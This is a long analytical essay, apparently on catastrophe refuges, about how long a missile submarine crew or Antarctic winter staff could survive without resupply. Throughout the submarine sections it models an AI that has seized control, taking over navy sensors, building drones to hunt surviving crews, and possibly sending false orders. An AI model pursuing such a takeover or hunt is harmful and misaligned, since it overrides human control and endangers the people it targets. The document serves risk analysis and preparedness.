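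Turchin and Green's figure of five years of supplies assumes swapping an Ohio-class boat's 24 missiles, at 59 tonnes each, for the same weight of stores. The boats now carry fewer missiles because the United States sealed four tubes on each to comply with New START, an arms treaty with Russia. The treaty expired in February 2026, but the Arms Control Association still gives 20 missiles per boat, and TWZ reports that nobody outside the navy seems to know how much work reactivating the other four tubes would take. Twenty missiles weigh 1,180 tonnes, and that weight of stores would last 1,523 days, or a little over four years.

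A bigger problem with the sum is that boxes of food, clothing and medicines are much lighter for their size than missiles, so they would fill the tubes long before they weighed as much. A Trident missile weighs 59 tonnes and is about 13.4 metres long and 2.1 metres across, so it takes up roughly 47 cubic metres and is denser than seawater. If a mixture of tins, sacks and boxes packs at 0.6 tonnes per cubic metre, which is only a guess, the space of one missile holds 28 tonnes.

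| What replaces the missiles | Total stores | Use per person per day | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 missiles' weight of stores | 1,416 tonnes | 5 kg | 1,827 days |
| 20 missiles' weight of stores | 1,180 tonnes | 5 kg | 1,523 days |
| 20 missiles' volume of stores | 560 tonnes | 5 kg | 723 days |
| 20 missiles' volume, used sparingly | 560 tonnes | 2.5 kg | 1,445 days |

Turchin and Green thought daily use might be as low as 2 or 3 kg, so four years is still possible. Two years is a safer estimate for a crew that needs clothing, medicines and spare parts as well as food.

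Much smaller changes would also help. At 1.7 kg per person per day, the weight of NASA's rations, 28 tonnes of food in a single missile tube would feed 155 people for another 106 days, more than doubling the usual 90-day supply. A British boat might not have to give up any missiles. Altman and Newdick report that only eight of its 16 tubes are filled in practice. If the navy could use the other eight for storage, they would hold 224 tonnes, enough to supply 140 people for 320 days at 5 kg per person per day.

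A crew already at sea can't make any of these exchanges. Lifting out a missile takes a crane at a specially equipped wharf, and hundreds of tonnes of supplies would have to be waiting there. The crew could empty the tubes by firing the missiles, but it would still have no supplies to put in them. It could carry food aboard through the ordinary hatches if it found a port or a ship with some to spare. A 90-day supply for 155 people weighs about 24 tonnes, which sailors could load by hand.

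The navy did something similar in a shipyard when it converted four Ohio-class boats to carry cruise missiles. Each has 22 tubes available for other payloads, and some of these tubes can hold stowage canisters for special forces, according to 19FortyFive. The first, USS Ohio, went out of service for its conversion in October 2002. A refuge conversion would be simpler, but it would have to be finished before the catastrophe (its cost is covered in the later section on preparation).

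### Five years without a dockyard

Turchin and Green did not calculate their other limit, the five years that a boat might last without an overhaul. It happens to match the five years of supplies, which makes the plan look more consistent than it is. No missile submarine has come close to staying out that long, and the 217 days HMS Vengeance spent at sea are only about an eighth of it.

Altman and Newdick's photographs show the boat after those 217 days, covered in brownish-green growth, with worn masts and rust where sound-absorbing tiles had fallen off. Tom Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, told them that its condition was a sign of a job well done. The growth would slow a boat down and the missing tiles would make it easier to detect, but neither would stop it supporting a crew. Blocked cooling-water inlets or a leaking seawater pipe would be much more serious.

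Some faults could kill everyone aboard before the crew had time to repair them. The Sunday Post reported that in late 2023 a faulty depth gauge left a British submarine sinking towards the depth at which water pressure could crush it. Engineers noticed in time, but a tired and hungry crew in its third year at sea might not.

The British record allows a crude estimate of how often a serious fault occurs. The eight patrols that Navy Lookout counted lasted at least 40 months in total, and three later patrols of over 200 days each bring that to about 60. During that time at least one boat, which was due to relieve HMS Vengeance in November 2026, had to turn back for help. If m is the chance of such a fault in any month, the chance of getting through n months without one is (1 − m)ⁿ.

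| Monthly chance of a serious fault | 7 months without one | 2 years without one | 5 years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 | 89% | 67% | 36% |
| 1 in 30 | 79% | 44% | 13% |

The first row is probably too optimistic for a long stay, because the British boats returned to port for maintenance between patrols. The American navy also plans several weeks of work in port after each patrol. Without this maintenance, small faults would accumulate and m would rise every year. But a navy may recall a boat for a fault that would not stop it from serving as a refuge, such as a problem with the missiles.

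A boat's age also affects how long it could stay out. Turchin and Green proposed converting old submarines as they left service, which would save money but leave the crew with the most worn machinery and the least reactor fuel. In 2023 an official said that an 18-month maintenance period planned by the American navy would extend the life of an Ohio-class boat by three years, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026). The boat would still visit port regularly during those three years.

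Five years under water therefore looks more like an outer limit than a sensible plan. A boat could provide shelter for longer if it didn't have to keep diving. Turchin and Green point out that a refuge submarine could stay in one place, with less wear on its engines, and in most catastrophes could remain on the surface. There the crew could breathe outside air, so a failed scrubber would no longer threaten their lives. They would lose most of their protection from an adversary that was pursuing them, but they might not need it if that adversary had stopped functioning.

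### A crew with no news from home

Turchin and Green thought the people aboard were one of the weakest parts of the plan. They expected enormous stress and internal conflicts after a catastrophe, but were somewhat reassured that there was no known case of mass psychosis on a submarine. Crews at the time normally changed about every three months.

The long British patrols provide newer evidence. Rob Forsyth, a retired submarine commander who now campaigns against Trident, told The Sunday Post that in his day "three months was the longest for keeping your sanity". Crews have since completed many patrols twice as long, some without knowing when they would get home. In 2024 the boat due to relieve HMS Vengeance was months late. A serving submariner told the newspaper that "so many" colleagues were off sick for mental health reasons. This single anonymous account gives no figures, but it suggests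 that long patrols do lasting harm to some sailors even when the crew as a whole keeps working.

All those crews had reason to think their families were alive, and the Royal Navy tries to shield them from bad news. Sailors receive one message a week of up to 120 words and cannot reply. Officials read each message first and may remove anything distressing. Head Topics' *HMS Vengeance Crew Return From 217-Day Patrol Amid Personal Tragedies* recounts that one senior officer's father died three months into the patrol and that the officer learned of it four months later, when the boat was back in British waters.

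The navy evidently fears that a single death in the family could affect a sailor's work. After a loss of control, the whole crew might get that kind of news at once, or might have to live with not knowing. The captain couldn't hide the problem for long, because the weekly messages would stop for everyone. Some of the crew would probably want to go home and look for their families, while others would want to stay hidden, and one boat couldn't do both. The captain would also have less authority if no navy remained to pay or punish the sailors.

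The food calculations assume that the crew stays out until the stores are gone. But it might head for land within weeks, with most of the food uneaten. Training and an agreed plan for when messages stop could help, but nobody has tested either on a crew that believed its country had been destroyed.

Neil Greenberg, a professor of defence mental health at King's College London, suggested that returning submariners get their best immediate support from colleagues who have had similar experiences. Members of a bereaved crew would have such colleagues, but those colleagues would be grieving too.

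## How a submarine at sea might be found

A submarine crew with months of food would still have to stay hidden for those months. Navies have hunted each other's missile submarines since the 1960s, mostly by listening for them. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reviews how well each detection method works and how it might improve over the next 20 years, in the context of a conflict between the United States, Russia and China. After a loss of control, a single adversary might control the sensors of all three countries, and perhaps nobody would be left to jam them.

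### Sound

A submarine's pumps, turbines and propeller make noise, and sound travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves. Passive sonar picks up this noise with underwater microphones. It makes no sound, so the submarine's crew has no warning. A single set of microphones usually gives the direction of a sound but not its distance.

The range depends as much on the background noise as on the boat. If sound spread equally in all directions, the range would be

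R = k × √(boat's noise / background noise)

where k is a constant for the sonar and both noises are measures of power. A boat with a hundredth of the noise would be audible only a tenth as far away. Stefanick reports that the background noise in deep parts of the South China Sea can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which would change the range just as much. Real ranges are harder to predict, because layers of warm and cold water bend the sound and the seabed absorbs some of it.

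Passive sonar can fail at very short distances. In 2009 HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine Le Triomphant collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had heard the other. Some boats are easier to hear. Wu (2011), in *Survivability of China's Sea-Based Nuclear Forces*, judged China's Type 094 missile submarine noisy and vulnerable even in shallow water. Later versions seem to be quieter, and a retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy couldn't be confident of finding Chinese boats once a crisis had begun.

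Stefanick quotes a Chinese naval study that calculated how far away American sonars could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, near Okinawa:

| Passive sonar | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Towed behind a ship | 1 to 6 km | 3 to 49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5 to 63 km | 50 to 90 km |

These ranges are calculated, and those for an Ohio-class boat would presumably be shorter. A submarine moving slowly can be detected only at a much shorter range, which helps a refuge because its crew has no reason to hurry.

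Seabed arrays like the one in the table can listen for years and send their data ashore by cable. They work best in straits that submarines have to pass through. To cover 15 million km² of open ocean, an adversary would need at least 5,300 arrays with a range of 30 km, or about 190,000 with a range of 5 km. The cables and shore stations need repair, so an AI without human maintainers might lose the arrays it had taken over.

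Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and listens for the echo, so it can detect even a silent boat. But the pulse weakens as it spreads, and so does the echo on its way back. In the simplest case, the echo's strength falls with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the range takes a pulse 16 times as powerful. In the Yellow Sea, one type of active sonar has a range of 3.5 to 5 km, depending on the season and the depth. Lower-pitched sonars can reach farther.

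An active sonar's pulse has to reach the submarine and echo back, but the crew hears it after a one-way trip, so they can usually detect the sonar well before it detects the boat, and steer away. Navies use active sonar sparingly because it shows an enemy where the ship is. An AI that had no enemy to fear could leave its sonars on all the time. It could also separate the transmitters from the receivers, so the crew would hear the pulses but wouldn't know where the silent receivers were.

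### Traces other than sound

A steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. An aircraft with a magnetic detector can pick this up at about 1 km, according to Stefanick, but the distortion falls with the cube of the distance. Some claim that quantum magnetometers, which measure fields through the behaviour of atoms, could detect a missile submarine at 6 km. That would take a sensor 216 times (6³) as sensitive, and CSIS's *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare* warns that such sensors also pick up vibration, temperature changes and electromagnetic clutter. The electric field around a hull is even less useful, because natural noise hides it beyond some tens of metres.

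A moving submarine also leaves a turbulent wake. Where the sea has layers of different density, it pushes heavier water up into lighter water, and the heavier water then sinks back and sets off internal waves. If these waves reach the surface, they alter the small ripples there, and a radar satellite might detect the change through cloud or at night. Asia Times lists such ripples, and small differences in surface temperature, among the traces that satellites can pick up. The effect is real, but Stefanick found no evidence that a satellite could reliably detect a slow, deep boat. The chance of detection falls sharply when the submarine is deeper or slower or the wind is stronger, and surface ships leave wakes too.

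The reactor's heat is hard to detect. Suppose a boat at 5 knots releases 20 megawatts into a wake 20 metres wide and 20 metres high. Each second's heat spreads through about a thousand tonnes of water and warms it by roughly 0.005°C. Some of the warmer water may never reach the surface, because it stops rising once it meets water of the same density.

Many kinds of plankton flash blue when something disturbs the water around them, so a submarine can leave a faint glow behind it. A camera on an aircraft might see the glow on a dark night if the submarine was shallow. But if seawater halves the light every 15 metres, a glow 150 metres down is about a thousandth as bright by the time it reaches the surface. Breaking waves also set off flashes there. No navy has publicly shown that it can track a deep submarine this way.

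The hull itself could also be detected by lidar, which sends pulses of laser light into the sea and measures the reflections. This works from an aircraft if the water is clear and the boat is near the surface, but it is much harder from orbit. A satellite moves at about 7 km a second, and Stefanick estimated that it would have to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a hull 10 metres wide three times as it passed. If those pulses covered a strip as wide as the hull, one satellite would need about seven years to scan 15 million km², even if it were always over that area. Clouds would also block the laser, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the Taiwan Strait.

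### Following the boat from port

The adversary could follow the boat from its base instead of searching for it. American attack submarines did this to Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War, and a former commander of the Pacific Fleet later recalled knowing exactly where the Soviet boats were. This method has the best record against missile submarines on patrol. It worked because the American submarines were much quieter than the Soviet ones and could manoeuvre behind them without being heard. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain such an advantage over Russia or China.

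Underwater drones have neither the speed nor the endurance to follow a missile submarine for weeks. They could work in relays, but nobody would know in advance where each handover would happen. Stefanick calculated that if a drone could signal the next one from 10 km away, drones would have to wait at every point of a 10 km grid. Covering 10 million km² would take 100,000 drones, not counting those under repair or in transit. A drone might instead attach a beacon to the hull, but a signal loud enough to hear from far away would also alert the crew.

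An AI that planned its attack could try to have something following the boats beforehand. Otherwise, it could use this method only against boats that sailed later.

### Searching the open ocean

Even if nobody followed the boat, the adversary would know roughly when and where it had dived. If it dived 10 days ago and has since travelled at up to 5 knots, it could be anywhere within 2,222 km of that point, an area of about 15.5 million km².

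If the boat lay still, searchers could cover the circle in strips and would be certain to find it at the end. A moving boat can cross into an area they have already covered. The chance of finding it after a random search is

P = 1 − exp(−swept area / search area)

Sweeping an area equal to the whole circle therefore finds the boat 63% of the time. Reaching 95% takes three times as much sweeping, and reaching 99% takes 4.6 times as much.

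If each drone moves at 5 knots and detects every submarine within 10 km on either side, with no false alarms, it sweeps a band 20 km wide and covers about 4,400 km² a day. On these assumptions, 100 drones have an 18% chance of finding the boat within a week, and 1,000 drones have an 87% chance.

Both the number of drones and the detection width are assumptions, and the result is equally sensitive to each:

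| Detection width | 100 drones | 1,000 drones | 10,000 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 km | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 6 km | 6% | 45% | 99.8% |
| 20 km | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 km | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

A width of 20 km is probably too high for a small drone. Stefanick used it for crewed attack submarines, which have long arrays and quiet machinery, whereas a small drone has a short array and its own motor noise close to the microphones. Against a slow and very quiet submarine, the width may be closer to 2 km, and 1,000 drones would then do no better than the 100 in the original example.

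The chance of finding the submarine depends just as much on the size of the search area. On a real coast perhaps half the circle would be land, which would raise the chance for 100 drones from 18% to 33%. If the adversary found the boat's patrol area in the navy's files, and that area was 1 million km², the same 100 drones would have a 96% chance of finding the boat within a week. A captain who suspected a loss of control would therefore have good reason to leave the assigned area.

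So far the circle has stayed the same size, but the boat would keep moving during the search. If the drones travel at the boat's top speed, and the circle grows from radius R₀ to radius R₁, the formula becomes

P = 1 − exp(−(N × w / π) × (1/R₀ − 1/R₁))

where N is the number of drones and w is the detection width. Over the week the radius grows from 2,222 km to 3,778 km, and the chance for 100 drones drops from 18% to 11%. In an ocean without shores they would never get past 25%, however long they searched, because the circle would grow faster than they could sweep it. Real oceans have shores, so the drones would eventually catch up, but a search that starts a few days earlier is worth far more than one that lasts a few days longer.

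Drones also have to refuel. Stefanick cites a Chinese design study in which a large drone with an improved power supply could travel 2,780 km at 5 knots, which takes about 12 days. If its base was 1,000 km from the search area, it would spend nine of those days travelling there and back. Keeping 100 searching at all times would therefore take about 360 drones, even if refuelling took no time.

False alarms slow the search further. If a drone gets a false contact after every 12 hours of searching and spends six hours checking each one, it searches only two-thirds of the time. A drone that finds the boat must also report it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* calls real-time data transmission from deep water "a distant aspiration", so the drone might have to surface to report and could lose the boat while doing so.

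Stefanick did a similar calculation for ten attack submarines searching for five missile submarines, each somewhere in its own known area of 600,000 km². The searchers would need about 180 days to have a 95% chance of finding any given missile submarine. After 60 days, they would have about a 10% chance of having found all five.

That is reassuring to a navy, because an enemy planning a surprise nuclear attack has to find every boat before attacking. It should reassure the crew much less, because an adversary that hunts survivors can sink the boats one at a time, and by the same calculation each boat has a 62% chance of being found within those 60 days.

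### What machine learning could add

Machine learning might help by combining signals too weak to be useful separately. Suppose three kinds of sensor each scan the same 15.5 million km² in squares of 1 km². Each sensor flags the square containing the boat half the time, and wrongly flags one empty square in 1,000.

| Sensors that flag the same square | Chance that they flag the boat's square | False alarms | Chance that a flagged square holds the boat |
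|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 15,500 | 0.003% |
| Two | 25% | About 16 | 1.6% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.02 | 89% |

One sensor alone would be useless, but a square that all three flagged would be worth attacking. All three would flag the right square in only one scan out of eight, but by scanning every day the adversary would probably succeed within a week. A good algorithm could do better than requiring all three to agree, for instance by detecting weak flags that move across the map at a submarine's speed.

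The example makes two generous assumptions. It assumes that the sensors err independently, although a storm could easily cause errors in two of them at once. It also assumes a 50% chance of detection, which no known method of scanning a whole ocean comes near for a slow, deep boat. If each sensor flagged the boat's square only 1% of the time, only about one in every 15,500 squares that all three flagged would hold the boat. An algorithm can make better use of the data, but it can't recover a signal that never reached the sensor.

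Sandboxx's *New advances in submarine detection could upend nuclear deterrence as we know it* describes AI as central to a revolution in submarine hunting, because it can analyse many streams of data much faster than people can. That speed would help an adversary with thousands of sensors to monitor. However, Stefanick notes that detection programs based on neural networks still perform worse as the signal weakens relative to the noise, and that the most successful ones also use knowledge of ocean physics.

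*Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found that only AI-enhanced processing of passive sonar offered a real, though gradual, improvement. In the search example, a gradual improvement might increase the detection width from 2 km to 3 km. With 1,000 drones, the chance of finding the submarine in a week would then rise from 18% to 26%.

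These analysts don't consider that an adversary in control of a navy's computers could have recordings of the noise its submarines make. Navies record this noise to make their submarines quieter, and the recordings would be ideal for training a program to recognise the submarines.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

The fear that new technology will make submarines easy to find predates modern AI. The Strategist's *Prospects for game-changers in submarine-detection technology* describes bouts of "transparent oceans anxiety" in the 1970s and 1980s, and notes that the fear is partly impossible to disprove because a breakthrough could always come later.

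The best-known recent argument that the oceans will become transparent is *Transparent Oceans?*, by Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) at the Australian National University. They concluded that this was "likely", and from some perspectives "very likely", by the 2050s. They imagined a dense network of drones, satellites and seabed sensors that would search for magnetic, chemical, biological and other traces as well as sound. They expected that efforts to hide submarines would only lower the probability of detection from very likely to likely.

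These conclusions rest on expert judgement rather than tests at sea. The team met for a two-day workshop in 2019, listed the developments that might matter, and judged how strongly each would influence the others. It rated every link as either 75% or 90% likely, and software combined these ratings with opinions drawn from published papers. In the last step, the team gave a 90% rating to each of two developments that favour transparency, better knowledge of the ocean and the ability to join sensors into one system, and a 75% rating to better concealment, which opposes it. A team that expected concealment to keep pace would have chosen different ratings and probably reached a different answer. Norman Friedman, a naval historian writing for the same university project, had concluded a year earlier that missile submarines would probably become less vulnerable.

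More recent analysts also disagree. Finabel (2026), a research centre for European armies, suggests that drones, computing and detection by means other than sound may help break the long stalemate between submarines and their hunters. But Stefanick considers American boats at sea "essentially invulnerable" now and probably for at least 20 years. Sanchez sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that are currently hard to find. 9DASHLINE's *Quantum sensors and submarine invulnerability* says quantum sensors won't make the boats vulnerable enough to threaten nuclear deterrence.

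The disagreement is partly about what counts as being able to find submarines. Bradbury and colleagues call an ocean transparent if sensors could detect a submarine in it, whereas Stefanick asks whether anyone could track a whole fleet for months despite decoys and jamming. Deterrence may survive the loss of several boats as long as one can still fire, but the crew of a refuge needs its own boat never to be detected while a weapon is in range.

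The public evidence supports the sceptics for now. In 2025 the Guardian described claims of new detection technology as largely speculative and mostly from China. In August that year, Chinese and Russian forces practised hunting submarines together near Vladivostok, sharing tracks and data about the sea in real time. Defense One's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* calls the exercise an early demonstration of a five-layer network that China plans to spread across several seas. Sharing data is a necessary step towards such a network, but it is much easier than finding a quiet submarine that is trying to hide in the open ocean.

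The sceptics' reasoning is weaker after a loss of control. Stefanick expects new technology to help the defenders most, because they can fill their home waters with sensors, decoys and mines. He also argues that rivals would notice a sensor network large enough to cover an ocean, and would jam or deceive it. Both arguments assume that the submarine still has a working navy on its side. If an AI controlled the sensors in Russian or Chinese home waters, it could use them to find the submarines they were meant to protect. American, British and French submarines in the open ocean would be safer, since the obstacles to finding them there are mostly distance and physics.

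### An adversary with years to build

An AI that had just taken control would probably be worse at finding submarines than the navies it had displaced. Attack submarines and most patrol aircraft need human crews, who might be dead or refuse to help. The AI might have only satellites, a limited number of drones and whatever seabed arrays still worked. With these, it could monitor straits and harbours but not the middle of an ocean.

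The AI could build more drones, but it would have only 90 days to find the boat if that was how long the crew's food would last. Suppose it added one drone a day from the first day, every drone kept searching, and the boat stayed within the same 15.5 million km². The chance of finding the boat within 90 days would be 69% with a detection width of 20 km and 11% with a width of 2 km.

If the crew went on half rations and stayed out for 180 days, those chances would rise to 99% and 37%, because the drone fleet keeps growing and twice the time allows four times as much searching. A boat with stores for four years would face a far larger fleet by the end. Each extra month at sea is more dangerous than the last if the adversary keeps building drones, so long endurance is most useful against an adversary that is indifferent or has failed.

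An AI that took control in 2045 might inherit a network of sensors that governments had spent 20 years installing to watch one another, instead of having to build its own. Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, told a US congressional commission that China was partway through arguably the most consequential expansion of undersea military power since the Cold War. Writers at the Hoover Institution think drones, quantum sensors and seabed sensors might revolutionise submarine operations in the late 2030s and 2040s, although all of these still face large obstacles.

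### Sinking a boat after finding it

A detection goes out of date quickly. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 270 km² an hour after it was detected, and 9,700 km² after six hours. An aircraft that arrived within the hour could drop listening buoys to find the submarine again before releasing a torpedo, but one that arrived after six hours would have a much larger area to search.

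Nuclear weapons need less precision. If a warhead exploding under water destroys any submarine within 3 km, each warhead covers 28 km². An adversary whose missiles arrived half an hour after the detection would need at least three warheads to cover every place the submarine could have reached. After an hour it would need about ten, and after six hours more than 340.

Drones that carried their own torpedoes could attack at once, but they would have to be larger and more expensive than those in the search example, so the adversary could build fewer of them. Mines are simpler but effective only within some tens of metres, so they would be almost useless in the open ocean, though very dangerous near a port.

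The crew could fight back with the torpedoes that missile submarines carry for self-defense. But firing one makes a lot of noise, and an adversary with hundreds of drones could lose a few and continue the search.

### Coming up

When the food runs out, the crew has to surface and lose much of its protection. Satellite cameras and radar can detect a surfaced submarine, and Stefanick says that combinations of satellites can already revisit most of the ocean every few hours. The crew could try to surface between passes, but its predictions of the satellites' orbits would become unreliable after a few weeks without updates.

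Sending a radio message may be just as risky, because other satellites can locate the transmitter. Listening is much safer, because a submarine can receive signals through an antenna just below the surface without sending anything. But the crew couldn't be sure that a message was genuine (the later section on preparation covers false orders).

The submarine would then need somewhere to land its crew. An Ohio-class boat is about 170 metres long and needs about 11 metres of water, so it is too large for most fishing harbours. The locations of naval bases that could take it are well known, and an adversary could mine their approaches or place sensors there. The crew might do better to surface off a remote coast at night and send people ashore in inflatable boats. A few could stay aboard and submerge before the next satellite passed, so that the submarine would not reveal where the others had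 landed.

The hardest decision would be whether to surface early, while the crew still had enough food to submerge again. A crew that heard nothing for months might conclude that the AI had failed, but an AI still waiting for submarines to surface would have no reason to broadcast either.

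## How long an Antarctic station could last without resupply

The winter crew of an Antarctic station has to live on what arrived the summer before. It has no ship and usually no aircraft, so it usually can't leave if food runs out, whereas a submarine crew can sail to land. But a station has far more storage space than a submarine, and its crew can breathe the air outside and melt ice for water.

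Roughly 1,000 people spend the winter in Antarctica, and about 5,000 are there at the height of summer, not counting tourists. Three American stations show how much conditions vary. McMurdo is a small town with a harbour on Ross Island, Amundsen-Scott stands on thick ice at the South Pole, and Palmer is on an island off the Antarctic Peninsula. The U.S. Antarctic Program's *2025-2026 Science Planning Summary* gives these estimates:

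| Station | People in summer | People in winter | Main summer season opened | Winter season began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McMurdo | 952 | 188 | 3 October 2025 | 17 March 2026 |
| South Pole | 170 | 45 | 1 November 2025 | 14 February 2026 |
| Palmer | 44 | 20 | 13 October 2025 | 14 April 2026 |

### How supplies arrive

Every summer an icebreaker cuts a channel through the sea ice so that supply ships can reach McMurdo. In January 2026 a tanker delivered nearly 5 million US gallons (19 million litres) of diesel, which DVIDS's *MSC Chartered Ship Completes Fuel Delivery for Operation Deep Freeze 2026* describes as all the fuel the station needs for two years.

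Some of this fuel goes on to the South Pole, in ski-equipped aircraft or behind tractors that drive 1,030 miles across the ice. brr.fyi's *South Pole Electrical Infrastructure*, written by an IT worker who wintered there in 2023, explains that an aircraft burns 1.33 pounds of fuel for every pound it delivers, while the tractors burn 0.56. The convoys make the trip three times a summer. After the last aircraft leaves in February, no people or supplies arrive for eight to nine months, according to *Week 27 at the Pole*, from the station's IceCube neutrino observatory.

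Palmer Station has no airstrip and depends on ships from Chile. In 2010 the research ship Laurence M. Gould made eight or nine visits a year, but it left the American programme in 2024. In its 2026 budget request, the US government then proposed ending the lease of the programme's other research ship, the Nathaniel B. Palmer, and cutting the budget of the National Science Foundation, which runs the programme, by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut to the foundation's budget. With fewer ships, the station is harder to supply in ordinary years, but it could last longer in a catastrophe if the operator responds by leaving more food and fuel there at each visit.

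### Fuel at the South Pole

The Antarctic Sun's *Fuels* reports that more than 450,000 gallons reach the South Pole each season and that the tanks hold about the same amount, so full tanks contain roughly a year's supply. If the station used this evenly from 14 February, it would have about 130,000 gallons left on 1 November, when the first aircraft were due. If none came, the tanks would be empty by mid-February, as the second winter was beginning. The fuel would last somewhat longer than this because visiting aircraft and field camps normally use some of it.

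The crew could also stop heating most of the station and move into one wing, called the Lifeboat, which has its own generators, boilers, water, kitchen and beds behind insulated fire doors. According to brr.fyi, the entire winter crew could survive there, though not comfortably. The Lifeboat's two generators can produce 250 kilowatts each, compared with 750 for each of the three in the main power plant. Raytheon Polar Services' operating procedure *South Pole Station Emergency Energy Conservation* sets out which equipment the crew should switch off first.

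If the Lifeboat needed an average of 150 kilowatts and each gallon of fuel produced 12 kilowatt-hours, the crew would burn about 110,000 gallons a year, a quarter of the normal amount. The generators' waste heat would help keep the wing warm. The first South Pole station, which was much smaller than today's, used a similar amount of fuel. In Cool Antarctica's *Delivery of diesel fuel*, a man who wintered there in 1960–61 recalls using 125,000 gallons in the year.

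Heating alone would take even less fuel. Planners at IceCube estimated that heating a single equipment container through the winter takes between 361 and 972 gallons. People need warmer rooms than drilling equipment does, but most of the station's fuel evidently goes to things a crew could survive without, including the telescopes.

Moving into the Lifeboat would be hard to reverse because pipes in the abandoned rooms would freeze and burst, so the crew might put off the move for months in case the aircraft came after all. Each month they waited would use about as much fuel as four months in the Lifeboat.

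### When food runs out before fuel

Food at the South Pole stays frozen in an unheated shed, even without power, because the average outdoor temperature is about −49°C. Cooks order most food years in advance. The blog brr.fyi mentions flight manifests listing 10,000 pounds of frozen poultry and says the station was "stocked up for another few years". That much poultry would give 45 people 200 grams a day for about 500 days.

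The stock would also last longer than planned, because the summer population wouldn't arrive. In an ordinary year the station feeds 170 people for 105 days and 45 people for 260 days, a total of 29,550 person-days. The same food would feed the 45 winterers alone for 657 days. If "another few years" means enough for two ordinary years, they would have food for about 1,310 days.

| How the 45 people live | Fuel used per year | Fuel lasts | Food lasts | Endurance |
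|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the whole station, as usual | 450,000 gallons | 365 days | 1,310 days | 365 days |
| With the fuel use of the 1960–61 station | 125,000 gallons | 1,310 days | 1,310 days | 1,310 days |
| In the Lifeboat only | 110,000 gallons | 1,490 days | 1,310 days | 1,310 days |

If the South Pole station kept running normally, fuel would run out before food, as people who know polar stations often say. If the crew moved into a small part of the station, the two would run out at about the same time. Food might well run out first, but the last two rows are too close, and the size of the food stock too uncertain, to be sure.

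How long the station could last also depends on when supplies stopped. If they stopped at the end of October, with 130,000 gallons of fuel left, the Lifeboat could run for about 430 days. If they stopped in January, when the station was full, there might be 170 people to feed instead of 45. The food would last less than a year, and the Lifeboat would be far too small for everyone. A smaller group would need less food but almost as much fuel.

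The Australian Antarctic Division's *Feeding the troops* lists 51,976 kg of frozen and chilled food in the 2016–17 order for its three Antarctic stations and Macquarie Island. Their kitchens serve about 152,000 meals a year, or 38,000 person-days at four meals a day, so each person gets almost 1.4 kg a day, not counting flour, rice and other dry goods. A total of 2 kg a day is therefore reasonable, and at that rate 45 people would need about 33 tonnes a year.

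A fire in a storage building could destroy much of this food. To guard against this, Australia's Mawson station keeps dehydrated meat, vegetables, biscuits and tins in a separate container, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *This week at Mawson* (2015). Concordia, a French and Italian station far inland, has five containers of frozen food outside and more at its summer camp, according to Dangoisse, who ran medical experiments there.

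### A coastal station: Palmer

RSA Engineering's *Palmer Station Major Systems Study* (2010) reports five years of fuel use at Palmer, ranging from 74,819 to 114,550 gallons a year. In the last of those years, the generators used 93,085 gallons, and heating and hot water for the laboratory building used another 20,486.

The station had two 125,000-gallon fuel tanks, both still in use when a visiting scientist wrote the blog post *Day one hundred twenty* (2019). But the operator had to keep enough empty space to hold the contents of one tank if it leaked, so the station probably never held the full 250,000 gallons. RSA Engineering also found that about 25,000 gallons of the fuel turned to wax at around freezing point, possibly because the tank's plastic lining was decomposing, and nobody could find a treatment that worked. A crew planning to live on stored fuel for several years would have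 to expect some losses of this kind.

If supplies stopped when Palmer had 125,000 gallons of usable fuel, the crew might first abandon the laboratory building. The other main building has 24 beds, enough for the 20 winterers, and it also housed the generators. They would have to improvise a kitchen there, since the existing one is in the laboratory building. They would then cut average electricity use from 143 kilowatts to perhaps 50.

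| What the crew does | Fuel used per year | 125,000 gallons last |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as usual | 114,550 gallons | 398 days |
| Abandons the laboratory building | 94,064 gallons | 485 days |
| Also cuts electricity to 50 kilowatts | 36,500 gallons | 1,250 days |

The last row again assumes 12 kilowatt-hours per gallon. Palmer's generators normally got about 15, but large engines waste fuel when they run at a fraction of their power.

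Palmer expects a ship every month or two, so it has less reason than the South Pole to store years of food. If it began the winter with enough food for six ordinary months, the 20 winterers could eat for about 290 days, since they wouldn't have to share it with a summer crew. With enough for an ordinary year, they could eat for 585 days. The six-month supply would run out before the fuel even if the crew carried on as usual, but the one-year supply would run out first only if they saved electricity.

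### McMurdo's larger reserve

Fuel managers at McMurdo have long worried about a missed tanker. The National Academies' *Polar Icebreakers in a Changing World* (2007) warned that the station's storage capacity of 9.5 million gallons was not enough to keep the programme going for a second year. The Antarctic Sun (2013) reported that capacity had grown to about 13 million gallons, enough for two years. A manager told Ground Support (2019) that the station could hold a three-year supply, including one year as a contingency.

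Those figures are all based on the aircraft continuing to fly. The transport planes use the most fuel on the continent, and they would stop flying after a catastrophe. McMurdo's electricity demand averages 1 to 2 megawatts. At 1.5 megawatts and 15 kilowatt-hours per gallon, its generators would burn about 880,000 gallons a year, so the 5 million gallons delivered in 2026 would run them for more than five years. Boilers and vehicles would shorten that, but the crew could save fuel by closing most of the buildings. An ordinary year's food for McMurdo, which houses 952 people in summer and 188 in winter, would feed the winter crew for almost three years.

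McMurdo is therefore probably a better refuge than the South Pole, and the two crews might do best to join up. The tractors are kept at McMurdo over the winter, so in the first summer its crew could use them to take fuel to the Pole or to bring the 45 people there back to the coast. Bringing them back would give McMurdo about a quarter more people to feed. But the route crosses crevasses, and the experienced drivers usually arrive with the summer crew.

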